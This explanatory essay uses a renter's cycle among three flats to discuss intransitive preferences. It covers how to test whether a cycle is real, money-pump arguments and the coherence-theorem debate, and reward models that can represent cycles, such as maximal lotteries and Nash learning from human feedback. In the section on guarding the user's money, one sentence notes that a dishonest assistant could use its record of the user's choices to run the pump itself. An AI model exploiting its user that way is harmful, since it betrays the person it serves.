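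The range matters when an assistant first sees a cycle. Suppose that users make a mistake in one choice out of ten. Over three questions, a user with a fixed ranking will show a cycle 9% of the time, and a user with a real cycle will show one 73% of the time. The chance that the observed cycle is real is 30% if 5% of users have a real cycle, and 73% if 25% do. If the user gives the same cyclic answers again, these chances rise to 81% and 96% respectively.

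### From a cyclic record to a real cycle

An assistant should first look for a hidden circumstance. It can sort the user's choices by day, place, budget or who the user was with, and by how it presented the options. If the choices within each group fit a ranking, the assistant should follow the ranking for the user's current circumstances. The adviser's choices, for example, never conflict when sorted by weekday. But if the assistant tries enough circumstances, some grouping will fit by luck, so it should check that the grouping also predicts the user's next few choices.

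If no circumstance explains the cycle, the assistant should test for noise. It should let the user answer "no preference", which most of these experiments did not allow. A user who is indifferent among three options and answers at random will produce a cycle a quarter of the time.

The assistant can then count how many new choices agree with the cycle. By the triangle inequality, a user who only switches between rankings will agree with it at most two times in three on average. If that user's choices are independent, with n for each pair, the chance that they all agree is at most (2/3)³ⁿ, which is 30% for one choice per pair, 9% for two and 2.6% for three. So even a user who always follows the 10-minute rule has to choose three times in each pair before the result is significant at the 5% level.

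Detecting a cycle takes more repetitions when the user sometimes chooses by mistake. The table shows how many give at least an 80% chance of detecting the cycle, while keeping the risk of a false alarm to 5%.

| How often the user's choices agree with the cycle | Sum of frequencies | Choices per pair | Choices in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| always | 3.0 | 3 | 9 |
| 90% in each pair | 2.7 | 7 | 21 |
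| 80% in each pair | 2.4 | about 24 | about 72 |
| 70%, 80% and 60% (the renter) | 2.1 | about 400 | about 1,200 |

The assistant should leave the choices that first drew attention to the cycle out of these totals. Five options allow 20 cycles of three, and an assistant that searches through all of them will often find one by chance. The assistant should also check that the user's choices on each pair follow the cycle more than half the time, since the sum can exceed 2 even when the user has a fixed ranking but makes mistakes more often on some pairs than on others. Only a cycle that passes these checks should count as real.

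Some everyday choices come up often enough to test for a cycle. A commuter who chooses between two of three routes every working day makes 21 choices in about a month. But a commuter as inconsistent as the renter would need 1,200 choices, which would take about five years, and by then the routes or the job may have changed.

People choose a flat only once every few years. The assistant could keep asking about the same three flats, but the user would remember their earlier answers and repeat them. Regenwetter and colleagues prevented this in their experiment by mixing in so many other gambles that each student made 818 choices, which few renters would agree to do. Response times don't help much either. In the two experiments that Alós-Ferrer and colleagues analysed, people took about two seconds or less per choice on average, whereas a renter may reply hours later because they were at work.

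The assistant will usually learn more from a renter's reasons for preferring one flat to another than from repeated choices. A renter who describes the 10-minute rule has explained why these three flats produce a cycle.

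## The money-pump argument and what it shows

A renter whose preferences really are cyclic can lose money by acting on them. Suppose the renter has reserved flat X for September, and the letting agency charges $10 to switch a reservation. The renter prefers Y to X, so they pay $10 and switch to Y. They prefer Z to Y, so they pay another $10 and switch to Z. They prefer X to Z, so they pay a third $10 and switch back to X, which leaves them with the flat they started with and $30 less.

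Many philosophers and economists have taken this money pump to show that cyclic preferences are irrational. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) credits Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955) with the first published example. In his retelling, a dean has three contracts for a candidate: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers the higher rank when the salaries are $500 apart, but the higher salary when they are $1,000 apart. The dean charges $20 for each change of contract, and has made $60 by the time the candidate is back at the full professorship. The candidate is following the same rule as the renter, with salary in place of the commute.

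### The argument in four premises

1. The renter strictly prefers Y to X, Z to Y and X to Z, and keeps these preferences throughout.
2. For each switch, there is some fee the renter would pay.
3. The renter acts on each preference as it comes up.
4. If preferences lead a person to pay for something they could have kept for free, those preferences are irrational.

The first three premises lead to the $30 loss, and the fourth turns the loss into a verdict on the cycle.

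The preferences have to stay the same, because otherwise the person may be getting something for their money. The adviser who likes to meet in whichever place is nearest might pay $1 on Monday to move a meeting to the alumni centre, $1 on Wednesday to move the next one to the library, and $1 on Friday to move the one after that to the coffee shop. She has spent $3 by the end of the week, but each dollar bought her a shorter walk.

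The renter doesn't have to be perfectly consistent, though. With the choice frequencies of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.60, and assuming a small fee doesn't change them, the renter would accept all three switches about a third of the time (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.34).

Gustafsson defends the willingness to pay by arguing that anyone who strictly prefers one option to another must prefer it by some margin. They would therefore still prefer it with a small enough fee attached. The fee can be anything the person would rather keep, including money.

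The renter meets this condition. A one-off fee of $10 is small next to a saving of $150 a month, and under the 10-minute rule the renter ignores money altogether when choosing between X and Z. We can calculate the largest rent increases that the renter who values m minutes at 1.5m² dollars a month would accept. Moving from X to Y saves $150 a month in rent and adds commuting that they count as a $96 loss, so they would still move if Y's rent were almost $54 a month higher. They would also accept an increase of almost $54 to move from Y to Z, and almost $84 to move from Z to X. One trip round the cycle could therefore add almost $192 a month to the rent of the flat they started with.

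### Seeing the offers coming

The philosopher Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that a person who sees where the trades are leading can refuse one. The objection matters because a seller who knows more than the buyer can take money from anyone, however sensible the buyer's preferences. To show that the cycle itself is at fault, the argument needs a seller who can announce every offer in advance and still make a profit.

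Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money Pump with Foresight*, uses backward induction, reasoning from the last offer back to the first, to work out what a person with foresight would do. Suppose the agency plans three offers but stops as soon as the renter refuses one. At the third offer, the renter would hold Z and pay to go back to X. Accepting the second offer therefore means ending up with X and $30 less. The renter would rather stay with Y, having paid only $10, so they will refuse the second offer. Knowing this, they accept the first offer and stop there, having paid $10 for a flat they like better than the one they had.

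Rabinowicz had once thought that foresight protected people from money pumps, but in 1997 he found a pump that works on people who have it. The agency again makes three offers in total, but now if the renter refuses one, the next offer is the same one again. The renter will accept the last offer, whatever it is, because it brings a flat they prefer and nothing comes after it. Refusing an earlier offer only means making one switch fewer in total, and the renter always prefers to be one step further round the cycle. If they refuse the first offer, they will make two switches and end up with Z, $20 poorer. If they accept it, they will make three and end up with X, $30 poorer. They prefer X, so they accept all three offers, knowing what will happen.

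This reasoning assumes that the renter would trust themselves to choose sensibly even after mistakenly refusing an offer. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) avoids this assumption with a pump in which accepting any offer ends the sequence. The renter holds X. The agency first offers to make no further offers if the renter pays $10. If they refuse, it offers to exchange X for Z for free, and if they refuse again, it offers to exchange X for Y for free. The table starts from the last offer.

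| Offer | If the renter accepts | If the renter refuses | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third: exchange X for Y | Y | X | accept |
| Second: exchange X for Z | Z | Y, through the third offer | accept |
| First: pay $10 to keep X | X and $10 less | Z, through the second offer | accept |

So the renter pays $10 for a flat they could have kept for free by refusing all three offers. They pay because they know they wouldn't refuse all three. Gustafsson adds more offers of the same kind until the person pays over $1 million at the start. This works only if the person's preferences stay the same when every option becomes a penny cheaper.

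### Sticking to a plan

The renter could avoid the fee by deciding at the start to refuse every offer and sticking to that decision. The philosopher Ned McClennen called this resolute choice. A resolute person looks at everything they could end up with, picks a plan that leads to something worth having, and carries it out even when they would otherwise prefer to do something else.

Being resolute requires a plan worth sticking to. Rabinowicz distinguishes benign cycles, in which the person can still make a reasonable choice when they see all the options at once, from vicious ones, in which they can't. A renter with a benign cycle might decide that any of the three flats would do and settle on X. A renter with a vicious cycle has no plan worth sticking to, because each flat still seems like the wrong choice compared with one of the others.

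Gustafsson argues in *Money-Pump Arguments* that resolute choice fails even when there is a plan. Suppose the resolute renter has refused the first two offers and now faces the offer of Y:

- If they still prefer Y, then refusing it means acting against their own preference, which Gustafsson considers irrational.
- If making the plan changed their preference, then they escaped by giving up the cycle, and the argument against cycles has succeeded.
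- If the plan left them unable to accept Y, then they never really had the choice.
- If they now care about keeping to the plan for its own sake, Gustafsson sees no good reason for it, because whatever led them to make the plan no longer matters.

These replies rely heavily on the principle that only the options still open to a person should affect what they choose. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, questions why anyone should accept such assumptions. People remember what they have turned down, and many would refuse to pay to get back a flat they had given up an hour earlier.

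Rabinowicz takes the middle position that self-control over time is useful but rationality doesn't require it. He compares a person at different moments to a couple with shared savings. Suppose the wife prefers Y to X and X to Z, while the husband prefers Z to Y. A seller can charge her to switch from X to Y, charge him to switch from Y to Z, and then charge her to switch back to X. Neither spouse has cyclic preferences, and each choice makes sense for the person making it, but the couple still loses money.

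### Does the loss show irrationality?

Rabinowicz concludes that exploitability alone doesn't prove anyone irrational, and he supports this with an example about belief. Suppose a person has good reason to fear that they will become too sceptical about some claim by next week, and they put the chance of this at one in five. If it happens, they will give the claim a 50% chance of being true, although they now think it would deserve 75% in that case.

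Suppose someone thinks they might become too sceptical of a claim. A bookmaker sells them two bets that are fair by their present estimates. The first costs $1 and pays $5 if they become too sceptical. The second costs $15 and pays $20 if the claim is true, with a full refund if they don't become too sceptical. If their view stays the same, they lose $1 on the first bet and get the refund on the second. If they become too sceptical, they gain $4 on the first bet, but they now value the second at only $10 and sell it back at a loss of $5. They lose $1 either way, just because they expected, with good reason, that their judgement might get worse.

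Rabinowicz acknowledges that the renter's case differs in one respect, because the renter expects to keep the same preferences throughout and so can't blame the loss on a worse future self. But the betting case still shows that well-founded attitudes can lead to a guaranteed loss. Condemning the cycle therefore also requires showing that the renter lacks good reasons for it, and ignoring an eight-minute difference in commute is not obviously unreasonable.

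Gustafsson replies that being rational can't be a matter of luck. If someone's preferences would make them knowingly pay for nothing in some possible situation, the preferences are irrational, even if the situation never arises. He adds that he isn't trying to show that cyclic preferences are likely to have bad effects, so an assistant could accept his whole argument and still not know how much its user stood to lose.

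### What counts as the same option

A person can also deny that they have a cycle by describing their options more finely. In an example from the philosopher John Broome, which Gustafsson discusses, someone prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. This looks like a cycle, but staying at home is cowardly only when the alternative is mountaineering. If we count staying at home as a coward and staying at home without being a coward as different options, the person has an ordinary ranking: staying at home without being a coward, then Rome, then mountaineering, then staying at home as a coward.

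Without some limit, this move would make any set of choices compatible with transitivity, because anyone could claim that flat X when the alternative is Y is a different option from flat X when the alternative is Z. Broome therefore treats two outcomes as different only if a person may rationally prefer one to the other, and Gustafsson uses a similar rule. It is rational to care about being a coward, but flat X has the same commute and rent whichever flat the renter turned down, so the renter's cycle remains.

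With this limit, the argument depends on what people may reasonably care about. The renter might say that they prefer Z to "X, after paying for what I could have kept for free". Gustafsson considers it irrational to mind having paid unnecessarily for its own sake, because the money is already gone. But many people hate being taken for a fool, and it isn't clear that they are mistaken.

Other critics say the argument confuses preferences about a moment with preferences about how a whole period goes. A tourist who takes a round trip on a scenic railway ends up back at the same station with less money, and nobody has exploited them. Someone who enjoys moving house might live in X, Y and Z in turn, pay for a van each time, and still have a consistent ranking of ways to spend those years.

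This is a good objection to any pump in which the person enjoys the stages along the way. It doesn't help the renter, who is only switching reservations and won't move until September. If they care only about where they will live and how much money they have, the three switches leave them with the same flat and $30 less. If critics extended the objection to say that people have preferences only about complete histories, almost any series of choices would be consistent with some ranking, and transitivity would tell us very little about everyday decisions.

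### Why a gap is harder to pump than a cycle

A person with a gap in their preferences can also end up paying for nothing. Suppose a traveller has booked a trip to Barcelona and has no preference between that and a trip to Lisbon, even if one of them costs $10 more. A seller offers to swap Barcelona for Lisbon for free, and then to swap Lisbon for Barcelona for $10. Since the traveller has no preference at either step, they might accept both offers and end up with their original trip and $10 less.

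But the traveller has no reason to accept either offer. Gustafsson calls such a pump non-forcing, and points out that it isn't a reliable way to make money. They may well stop after the first exchange, and then the seller has only traded one holiday for another.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley describes a policy that protects people with gaps in their preferences, which is never to choose an option worse than one they have already turned down. After giving up the original trip to Barcelona, the traveller would refuse to pay $10 to get it back. They don't prefer Barcelona at that price to Lisbon, so refusing doesn't go against their preferences. Thornley proves that the policy never requires people to act against their preferences if they can foresee the offers and their strict preferences are transitive.

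The renter's strict preferences are not transitive, so the policy has a drawback for them. Once they have switched from X to Y, the policy forbids Z, because they turned down X and prefer it to Z. But they also prefer Z to Y, so they can protect their money only by refusing a flat they would rather have.

Gustafsson has also constructed a money pump that forces people with gaps in their preferences to pay, but it needs more premises. One is that it's irrational to risk paying for nothing when there is nothing to gain by it. Another is that only the options still open should affect a choice, a principle that Thornley's policy violates.

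### The dispute over "coherence theorems"

Researchers in AI safety have often claimed that others can exploit any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility. An agent maximises expected utility if it gives each outcome a number and chooses the option with the highest average, weighted by probability. If the claim is true, and advanced AI systems will not let others exploit them, those systems will behave as if they had a utility function. Writers who make this argument often say that "coherence theorems" support it.

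The best-known candidate is the theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern. They proved that an agent's preferences fit expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms. Two of these are completeness, which rules out gaps, and transitivity, which here covers indifference as well as strict preference. The other two concern lotteries:

- Independence: a preference between two options survives when both become part of a lottery with the same chance of the same third option.
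- Continuity: no outcome is so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else.

*Money pumping*, a forum post on these axioms, states in its summary that people are vulnerable to money pumps "only to the extent" that they deviate from the axioms. Taken literally, this means that satisfying the axioms keeps a person safe from money pumps. The disputed claim is the converse, that violating them puts a person at risk.

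Thornley denies that any theorem establishes this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem connects the axioms with expected utility but doesn't involve exploitation. Dutch-book arguments, which are about bets that guarantee a loss, do involve exploitation, but they restrict a person's probabilities, not their preferences. The complete class theorem shows which policies are never worse than some alternative, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Money-pump arguments do connect the axioms with exploitation. They aren't theorems, however, because they need substantive premises, such as the one about options a person has turned down.

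One reply is that the label matters little, because Gustafsson lists his premises and anyone who grants them has to accept his conclusions. Another is that even an agent with gaps in its preferences must avoid cycles, because a seller can money-pump such an agent if its preferences are cyclic. The usual answer, that an agent with foresight would anticipate the trades, works against the standard pump but not against the one with the upfront fee.

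Thornley also points out that Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so they fail if gaps are acceptable. Gustafsson's argument against strict cycles doesn't assume completeness. Thornley therefore seems to be right that an agent can lack a utility function and still be safe from exploitation, as long as gaps are the only reason it lacks one. This doesn't apply to the renter, who has a strict cycle.

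### What people lose in practice

There is little evidence on whether anyone actually loses money this way. *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (Echenique, Lee and Shum, 2011) estimated how much money a trader could in theory extract from ordinary shoppers. It used checkout records of food purchases by 494 households at four grocery stores in a Midwestern American city from June 1991 to June 1993, divided into 26 four-week periods.

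Economists infer preferences from such records by looking at what else a household could have bought. Suppose coffee costs $2 a pack and cereal $1, and a household buys four packs of coffee and two of cereal for $10. Later, coffee costs $1 and cereal $2, and the household buys two packs of coffee and four of cereal, again for $10. Each time, the other basket would have cost $8, so the household seems to prefer each basket to the other. A trader could buy each basket when it costs $8 and sell it to the household when it costs $10, making $4 on sales of $20.

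The money pump index is this profit as a share of what the household spent, which is 20% in the example. For a chain of n baskets,

MPI = [p₁·(x₁ − x₂) + p₂·(x₂ − x₃) + … + pₙ·(xₙ − x₁)] / [p₁·x₁ + … + pₙ·xₙ],

where xₖ is the basket that the household bought at prices pₖ, and p·x is the cost of basket x at prices p. In *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (2024), economists likewise argue that the amount a trader could extract is a useful measure of how far someone departs from maximising a utility function.

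Echenique and his co-authors found violations in 396 of the 494 households. The index was typically about 6%, or $12.80 on the average monthly food bill of $213. The trader is fictional, so no household actually lost this money, and the figure applies only to the periods whose purchases conflict. A typical household had two or three conflicting pairs of periods out of a possible 325.

Many of these conflicts may not be real. Echenique and colleagues used shelf prices, but some shoppers paid less with coupons. When the researchers allowed for errors of that size, none of the violations was large enough to rule out consistent preferences. They acknowledge that this test is lenient, but even when they assumed errors a fifth as large, only about 5% of the violations were large enough to rule out consistent preferences.

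We can also learn little from the study about cycles like the renter's. Of the 396 households, 395 had at least one direct conflict between two baskets, as in the coffee and cereal example, and searching for chains of three and four baskets added only the one remaining household. A direct conflict may just mean that the household changed its mind or had guests one month. Nobody seems to have measured what people with cycles of three or more options lose to real sellers.

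The index was higher for older, poorer, less educated and smaller households. If sellers did exploit such inconsistencies, some of the people who lost most would be those who could least afford it, so this result matters for deciding whom to protect.

### Guarding the user's money

An assistant can protect its user without deciding whether cycles are irrational, as long as it knows that the user would rather keep the $30. It can record which flats the renter has held and what each switch cost, though a dishonest assistant could use the same record to run the pump itself. When the agency makes its third offer, the assistant can point out that accepting would return the renter to X with $30 less than they started with. When the agency asks for $10 to leave the renter alone, the assistant can point out that keeping X costs nothing, and offer to turn down the later exchanges for the renter. If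 the renter agrees, they get the benefit of resolute choice without needing the self-control to stick to a plan.

None of this tells the assistant which flat to book. Reversing any one of the three preferences would stop the pump, and each reversal puts a different flat first:

| Preference reversed | Resulting ranking |
|---|---|
| Y over X | X, Z, Y |
| Z over Y | Y, X, Z |
| X over Z | Z, Y, X |

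All three rankings protect the renter's money equally well, so the risk of loss gives the assistant no reason to choose one over another. The warning at the third offer doesn't resolve the choice either. A renter who heeds it keeps Z, has paid $20 in fees, and would still rather have X.

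## Preference models that can represent a cycle

If an assistant stores the renter's preferences as a ranking of the three flats, it can't warn them about a cycle, because a ranking can't contain one. It needs a model that can represent a cycle, and a way to choose a flat when each one loses to another.

### How a reward model distorts the cycle

The Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability that a user picks a over b as σ(r(a) − r(b)), where r is an option's reward and σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t). The rewards fitted earlier, to data in which each pair of flats was equally common, are about 0.41 higher for Z than for X or Y. The last column shows the choice frequencies these rewards imply.

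| Pair | Renter's choices | Best-fitting rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Y over X | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Z over Y | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| X over Z | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The fitted frequencies are 20 percentage points too low in every pair, and the fit predicts the wrong winner between X and Z. The fit gives each flat the right average win rate, so if it understates how often Y beats X, it must overstate how often Y beats Z by the same amount. The same applies to the other flats, so the error is equal in every pair, and more data would not reduce it.

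The ranking also depends on how often the user compared each pair. If the renter's choice frequencies within each pair stay the same, but the renter compares X with Z three times as often as the other pairs, the best-fitting rewards put X first, Z second and Y last. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) point out that a model that takes both options as input largely avoids this problem.

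*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives an exact test of whether Bradley–Terry rewards can fit a set of choice frequencies. The log odds of a frequency p are ln(p/(1 − p)), and rewards fit perfectly if and only if the log odds add up to zero around every loop of options. The renter's log odds add up to about 2.6, as calculated earlier, so no rewards can fit them perfectly.

This test is stricter than transitivity. In one of Xing's examples, a person picks A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time. They rank A first, B second and C third. But B wins 64% of its comparisons and A only 60%, so the fitted rewards put B first. Xing attributes this to people noticing some differences more easily than others. A may be much better than C in a way that is hard to see, just as Tversky's students could hardly tell neighbouring discs apart.

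In Xing's model, inattention alone weakens a preference without reversing it, so it can't produce the renter's cycle. The cycle would require another factor, such as a habit of picking whichever option comes first.

Xing also measured how badly rewards fit real data. The method splits the log odds into a part that rewards can represent and a circular part that they can't. For the renter, the circular part is 0.88 in each pair, a third of the total around the loop, and it makes up 83% of the sum of squared log odds. Xing applied the method to 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. The circular part made up 4.2% in that data, and noise alone would have produced about 2.5%. The difference was statistically significant but small. Because the votes came from many people judging many different prompts, they could contain a circular part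 even if no voter had cyclic preferences.

### Scoring pairs instead of options

A model can represent the renter's cycle if it gives a score s(a, b) to each pair of options, positive when the user prefers a and negative when they prefer b. The scores have to satisfy

s(a, b) = −s(b, a),

so that the order in which one names the options makes no difference to which is preferred. Mathematicians call this property skew-symmetry. In the 1980s the decision theorist Peter Fishburn built a theory of utility on scores of this kind, as a way of describing one person whose preferences need not be transitive.

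Bradley–Terry is the special case s(a, b) = r(a) − r(b), which makes the scores around any loop sum to zero. Without that restriction, we can use the renter's log odds as the scores, which are 0.85 for Y over X, 1.39 for Z over Y and 0.41 for X over Z. Applying σ to these scores gives back the probabilities 0.70, 0.80 and 0.60.

For three flats, a table of three numbers is enough. But new flats come on the market every day, and the assistant has to predict how the renter would compare flats they haven't seen. One approach is to give a language model the descriptions of two flats and train it to predict the choice. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) identifies two drawbacks. The prediction can change when the two descriptions swap places, and the number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of flats. A shortlist of 100 flats contains 4,950 pairs.

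Their General Preference Model processes each option only once. It turns the option into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which in the simplest case is an arrow in a plane. To score one option against another, it rotates one arrow by a quarter turn and takes the inner product with the other. If L is an arrow's length and θ its angle, measured anticlockwise, the score works out as

s(a, b) = L(a) × L(b) × sin(θ(a) − θ(b)).

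So an option beats every other option whose arrow lies less than half a turn clockwise from its own. Swapping the two options in a comparison changes only the sign of the score.

Suppose all three arrows have length 1, with X at 0°, Y at 120° and Z at 240°. Then Y is 120° ahead of X, Z is 120° ahead of Y, and X is 120° ahead of Z. The score for each pair is sin 120°, or about 0.87, and σ(0.87) is about 0.70. So the model predicts that the user picks Y over X, Z over Y and X over Z, each about 70% of the time. Changing the lengths to 0.53 for X, 1.83 for Y and 0.88 for Z gives the renter's actual frequencies of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.60.

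Bradley–Terry can be drawn in the same plane, with each option as an arrow ending at (−r, 1), where r is the option's reward. The tips all lie on one horizontal line above the origin, with higher rewards further to the left. Any two arrows are less than half a turn apart, so a chain of wins can never return to its start.

With more dimensions, the model works in several planes and adds up their scores. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with enough planes, it can represent any set of skew-symmetric scores. This flexibility is a drawback when the user has made few choices. If the renter has compared each pair only once and one mistaken choice created a cycle, a flexible model will reproduce that cycle as readily as a real one.

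### A fourth flat that beats all three

Suppose flat W comes on the market, with a 15-minute commute and a rent of $1,400. It has a shorter commute and a lower rent than X, Y and Z, so the renter prefers it to all of them. The cycle no longer matters, and the assistant should recommend W.

A single plane can't represent these preferences. For W to beat X, Y and Z, its arrow would have to be less than half a turn ahead of each of theirs, so those three arrows would all have to lie within one half of the circle. But then the one furthest ahead would beat the other two, so the three couldn't form a cycle. For example, if X, Y and Z are spaced 120° apart, W's scores against them always add up to zero, so W can't have a positive score against all three.

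*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves this limit and shows that two planes are enough to avoid it. In one plane, X, Y and Z form the cycle and W's arrow has length zero. In the other, X, Y and Z share an arrow, and W's arrow is a quarter turn ahead of it.

They also argue that no fixed number of planes can represent a best option alongside every possible cycle. Their proof is less general, because it assumes that the model has placed the cycle's arrows in the same positions in every plane, which leaves no room for W. With longer arrows, the same cycle would fit in one plane, leaving another for W. So the proof shows that training could leave no room for W, but not that it has to.

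Their own solution is the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model, which adds an ordinary reward to the rotating arrows:

s(a, b) = r(a) − r(b) + c(a, b),

where c(a, b) is the score from the arrows. The renter's preferences fit this form exactly. Let the rewards be 0 for X, −0.03 for Y and 0.47 for Z, and let equally spaced arrows contribute 0.88 to each win in the cycle.

| Pair | From the rewards | From the arrows | Total score | Choice frequency |
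|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y over X | −0.03 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Z over Y | 0.51 | 0.88 | 1.39 | 0.80 |
| X over Z | −0.47 | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.60 |

A reward of 1.5 or more now puts flat W ahead of the other three flats, whichever way its own arrow points, because the arrows can contribute at most about 1.02 to any score here.

An assistant can't reliably use the two parts to tell how cyclic its user's preferences are, because the parts don't separate cleanly. The circular part contains no ranking only if the arrows average out to zero. Huang and colleagues checked one trained model, found an average of (0.13, −0.51), and acknowledge that the arrows may be capturing some of the ranking.

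### What the tests measured

Zhang and colleagues built their cycles from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which an AI model rated answers for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. They looked for sets of three answers in which A beat B on one quality, B beat C on another, and C beat A on a third quality or on one of the first two. They then treated each win as an overall preference. The four datasets had between 216 and 363 examples each.

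The General Preference Model predicted 100% of the preferences correctly in all four datasets. The Bradley–Terry model scored 62.4%, 61.6%, 50.0% and 62.9%, which Zhang and colleagues liken to random guessing. But any ranking gets at least one of the three pairs in a cycle of three wrong, so no reward model could have scored above 67%. Bradley–Terry came close to that limit in three of the datasets.

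These results show that the model can learn a cycle, as the mathematics predicts, but not that it would find one in a real user's choices, because no person held these preferences. Still, the construction resembles one way that people come to have cyclic preferences. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a 2026 overview of preference learning, traces intransitivity to different attributes dominating different comparisons, as rent and commute do for the renter.

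Huang and colleagues used the same dataset to test a cycle of three answers plus a fourth answer that beat them all. Three of the six possible pairs include the best answer. All the successful models learned those three pairs first, which raised their accuracy from about 50% to about 75%, and then learned the cycle. The hybrid model learned the best answer faster than a General Preference Model with two planes and ended up more accurate. A General Preference Model with one plane failed to learn the cycle, as expected from the geometry.

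The evidence from ordinary comparisons is weaker. On RewardBench, which tests whether a model picks the better of two answers, Zhang and colleagues' model scored 82.3%, against 74.9% for Bradley–Terry, when both were built on a language model with 2 billion parameters. With 8 billion parameters, the gap was smaller, at 91.9% against 90.6%. Huang and colleagues then trained all three kinds of model and tested them on a newer version of the benchmark.

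| Model | Built on Gemma, 2 billion parameters | Built on Llama, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| General Preference Model, best version | 56.4% | 70.1% |
| Hybrid model, best version | 57.6% | 71.0% |

The General Preference Model's advantage almost disappeared, and the hybrid model's was about one percentage point. Even these gains may not come from representing cycles, since a model that uses more numbers per answer may describe the answers better in general. All the language models were far smaller than those behind current assistants.

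Training a chatbot with the richer model had the side effect of making its answers longer. In one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, its answers averaged 3,249 tokens (words or parts of words) after three rounds of training, compared with 1,969 for a chatbot trained on Bradley–Terry rewards. It beat a reference model more often than the Bradley–Terry chatbot did (41.5% of the time, compared with 38.6%), but slightly less often after a correction for length.

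### Choosing by lottery

An assistant that has modeled the cycle still has to pick a flat. It can pick at random, with probabilities chosen so that no flat is preferred on average to the random pick. This is called a maximal lottery. Halpern and colleagues trace the idea to Germain Kreweras and to Fishburn, who developed it in detail.

To find the lottery for the three flats, take each margin to be the choice frequency minus one half. Y beats X by 0.2, Z beats Y by 0.3, and X beats Z by 0.1. Let x, y and z be the probabilities of drawing flats X, Y and Z. The lottery must not lose on average to any of them:

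- Against X: 0.2y − 0.1z ≥ 0, so z is at most 2y.
- Against Y: 0.3z − 0.2x ≥ 0, so x is at most 1.5z.
- Against Z: 0.1x − 0.3y ≥ 0, so 3y is at most x.

Together these give x ≤ 1.5z ≤ 3y ≤ x. Since the chain begins and ends with x, all its terms must be equal, so x = 3y and z = 2y. The probabilities add up to 1, so they are 1/2 for X, 1/3 for Z and 1/6 for Y.

Each flat's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so X is drawn most often because Z beats Y by the widest margin. Y is the best reply to X, but an assistant that drew Y often would lose heavily to Z. The Bradley–Terry ranking instead puts Z first and X level with Y.

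A maximal lottery always exists, by John von Neumann's theorem about two-player games. If one option beats all the others, the lottery always picks it, so flat W would get probability 1. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that when there are no ties, the lottery mixes options only if no option beats all the others. It then mixes at least three.

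The lottery also handles duplicates better. Suppose flat X is one of three identical flats to let in its building. If every pair in the enlarged list comes up equally often, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry rewards rank Y first, because Y usually beats X and is now compared with three copies of it. The lottery still gives Y a probability of 1/6 and Z 1/3, and the three copies of X share the remaining half. Halpern and colleagues caution that this holds only for exact copies. A nearly identical flat can change the probabilities.

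The probabilities depend on how one measures the margins. Zhang and colleagues' training method uses log odds, which would give X 53%, Z 32% and Y 15%. If the assistant kept only the majority choice in each pair, each flat would have a probability of one third.

### Training a policy towards the lottery

A computer can solve for the lottery directly when the list of flats is short, but a language model has too many possible answers for that. Munos and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, therefore proposed Nash learning from human feedback, which reaches a similar result through training.

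They first train a model to predict which of two answers people prefer. Then they set up a game between two policies, where a policy is a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. Each player produces an answer, and the preference model estimates the chance that people prefer one to the other. The aim is to find

π* = arg max over π of the minimum over π′ of P(π over π′),

the policy that does best against its toughest opponent. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing policy alone. Halpern and colleagues explain that, for a single prompt with a finite list of answers, the equilibrium is exactly the maximal lottery.

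When preferences cycle, a policy trained only to beat its latest version may never reach the maximal lottery. It could move from X to Y, then to Z, and then back to X, like the renter switching reservations. Munos and colleagues' Nash-MD method instead trains the policy against a mixture of itself and the model it started from. They prove that the policy settles down in a simplified setting with a separate probability for each answer. It settles near the maximal lottery rather than exactly on it because the method also penalises the policy for moving far from where it started.

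*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) shows that several related methods also approximate maximal lotteries. Huang and colleagues' version changes the preferences during training, giving more weight to the ranking at first and to the circular part later. In one experiment, this won 41.9% of comparisons after a correction for length, against 40.6% with constant weights and 38.7% when the circular part came first.

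### From a crowd to one renter

Most of this work is about groups. Munos and colleagues interpret each frequency as the chance that "a randomly chosen human" prefers one answer to another. Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend maximal lotteries partly because these lotteries respect the majority, while Liu and colleagues value them for preserving minority views. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) goes further and aims for policies that represent groups in proportion to their size. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) also treats training language models as a problem in social choice theory, which studies how groups decide.

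In a group, the lottery is appealing because it is fair. Ana, Ben and Carla's majority preferences form a cycle with equal margins, so the lottery gives each flat a one-in-three chance, and each housemate is equally likely to get their first choice. An assistant choosing for a single renter doesn't have to be fair between people, so it lacks this reason to draw lots.

Fishburn's theory provides a different reason, which does apply to one person. It extends the pair scores to lotteries by averaging, so a person prefers one lottery to another when its average score against the other is positive. Someone who fits this theory would never prefer a single flat or another lottery to the maximal one, so it is the one choice the assistant could give them that they wouldn't want to exchange.

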